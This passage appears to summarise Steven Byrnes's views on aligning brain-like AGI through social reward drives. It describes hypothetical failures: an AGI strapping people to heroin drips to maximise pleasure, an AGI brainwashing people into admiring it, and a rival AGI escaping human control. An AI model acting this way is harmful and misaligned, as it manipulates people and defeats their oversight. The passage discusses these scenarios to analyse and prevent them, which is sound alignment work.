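Sympathy Reward or Approval Reward could be disastrous alone. An AGI with only Sympathy Reward might strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips to maximise their pleasure. Approval Reward should work against this, since in people it leads to pride in following norms and respecting what others want. But an AGI driven mainly by Approval Reward might brainwash people into admiring it. Byrnes hopes that some balance between the two would be safe, though he doesn't know what that balance is.

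Byrnes's favourite proposal combines the two approaches by aiming at one particular trait and using social drives to produce it. The AGI would have an innate dislike of confusion. This might lead it to take pride in finding out the truth and sharing it honestly, just as Bob's liking for wine led him to take pride in being a connoisseur. The AGI would then study how to protect the world from dangerous AI and tell people what it finds. Byrnes says he hates this plan and expects it to fail, but the others he can think of seem worse to him.

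This ranking depends on his assumption that other groups would build brain-like AGIs within a year or two of the first, and quite possibly within months. One of these could escape human control, so he considers an AGI that safely cured cancer irrelevant to the problem he is trying to solve. A controlled AGI with a limited job would be worth more to readers who expect slower progress, and its goal might be concrete enough for programmers to specify.
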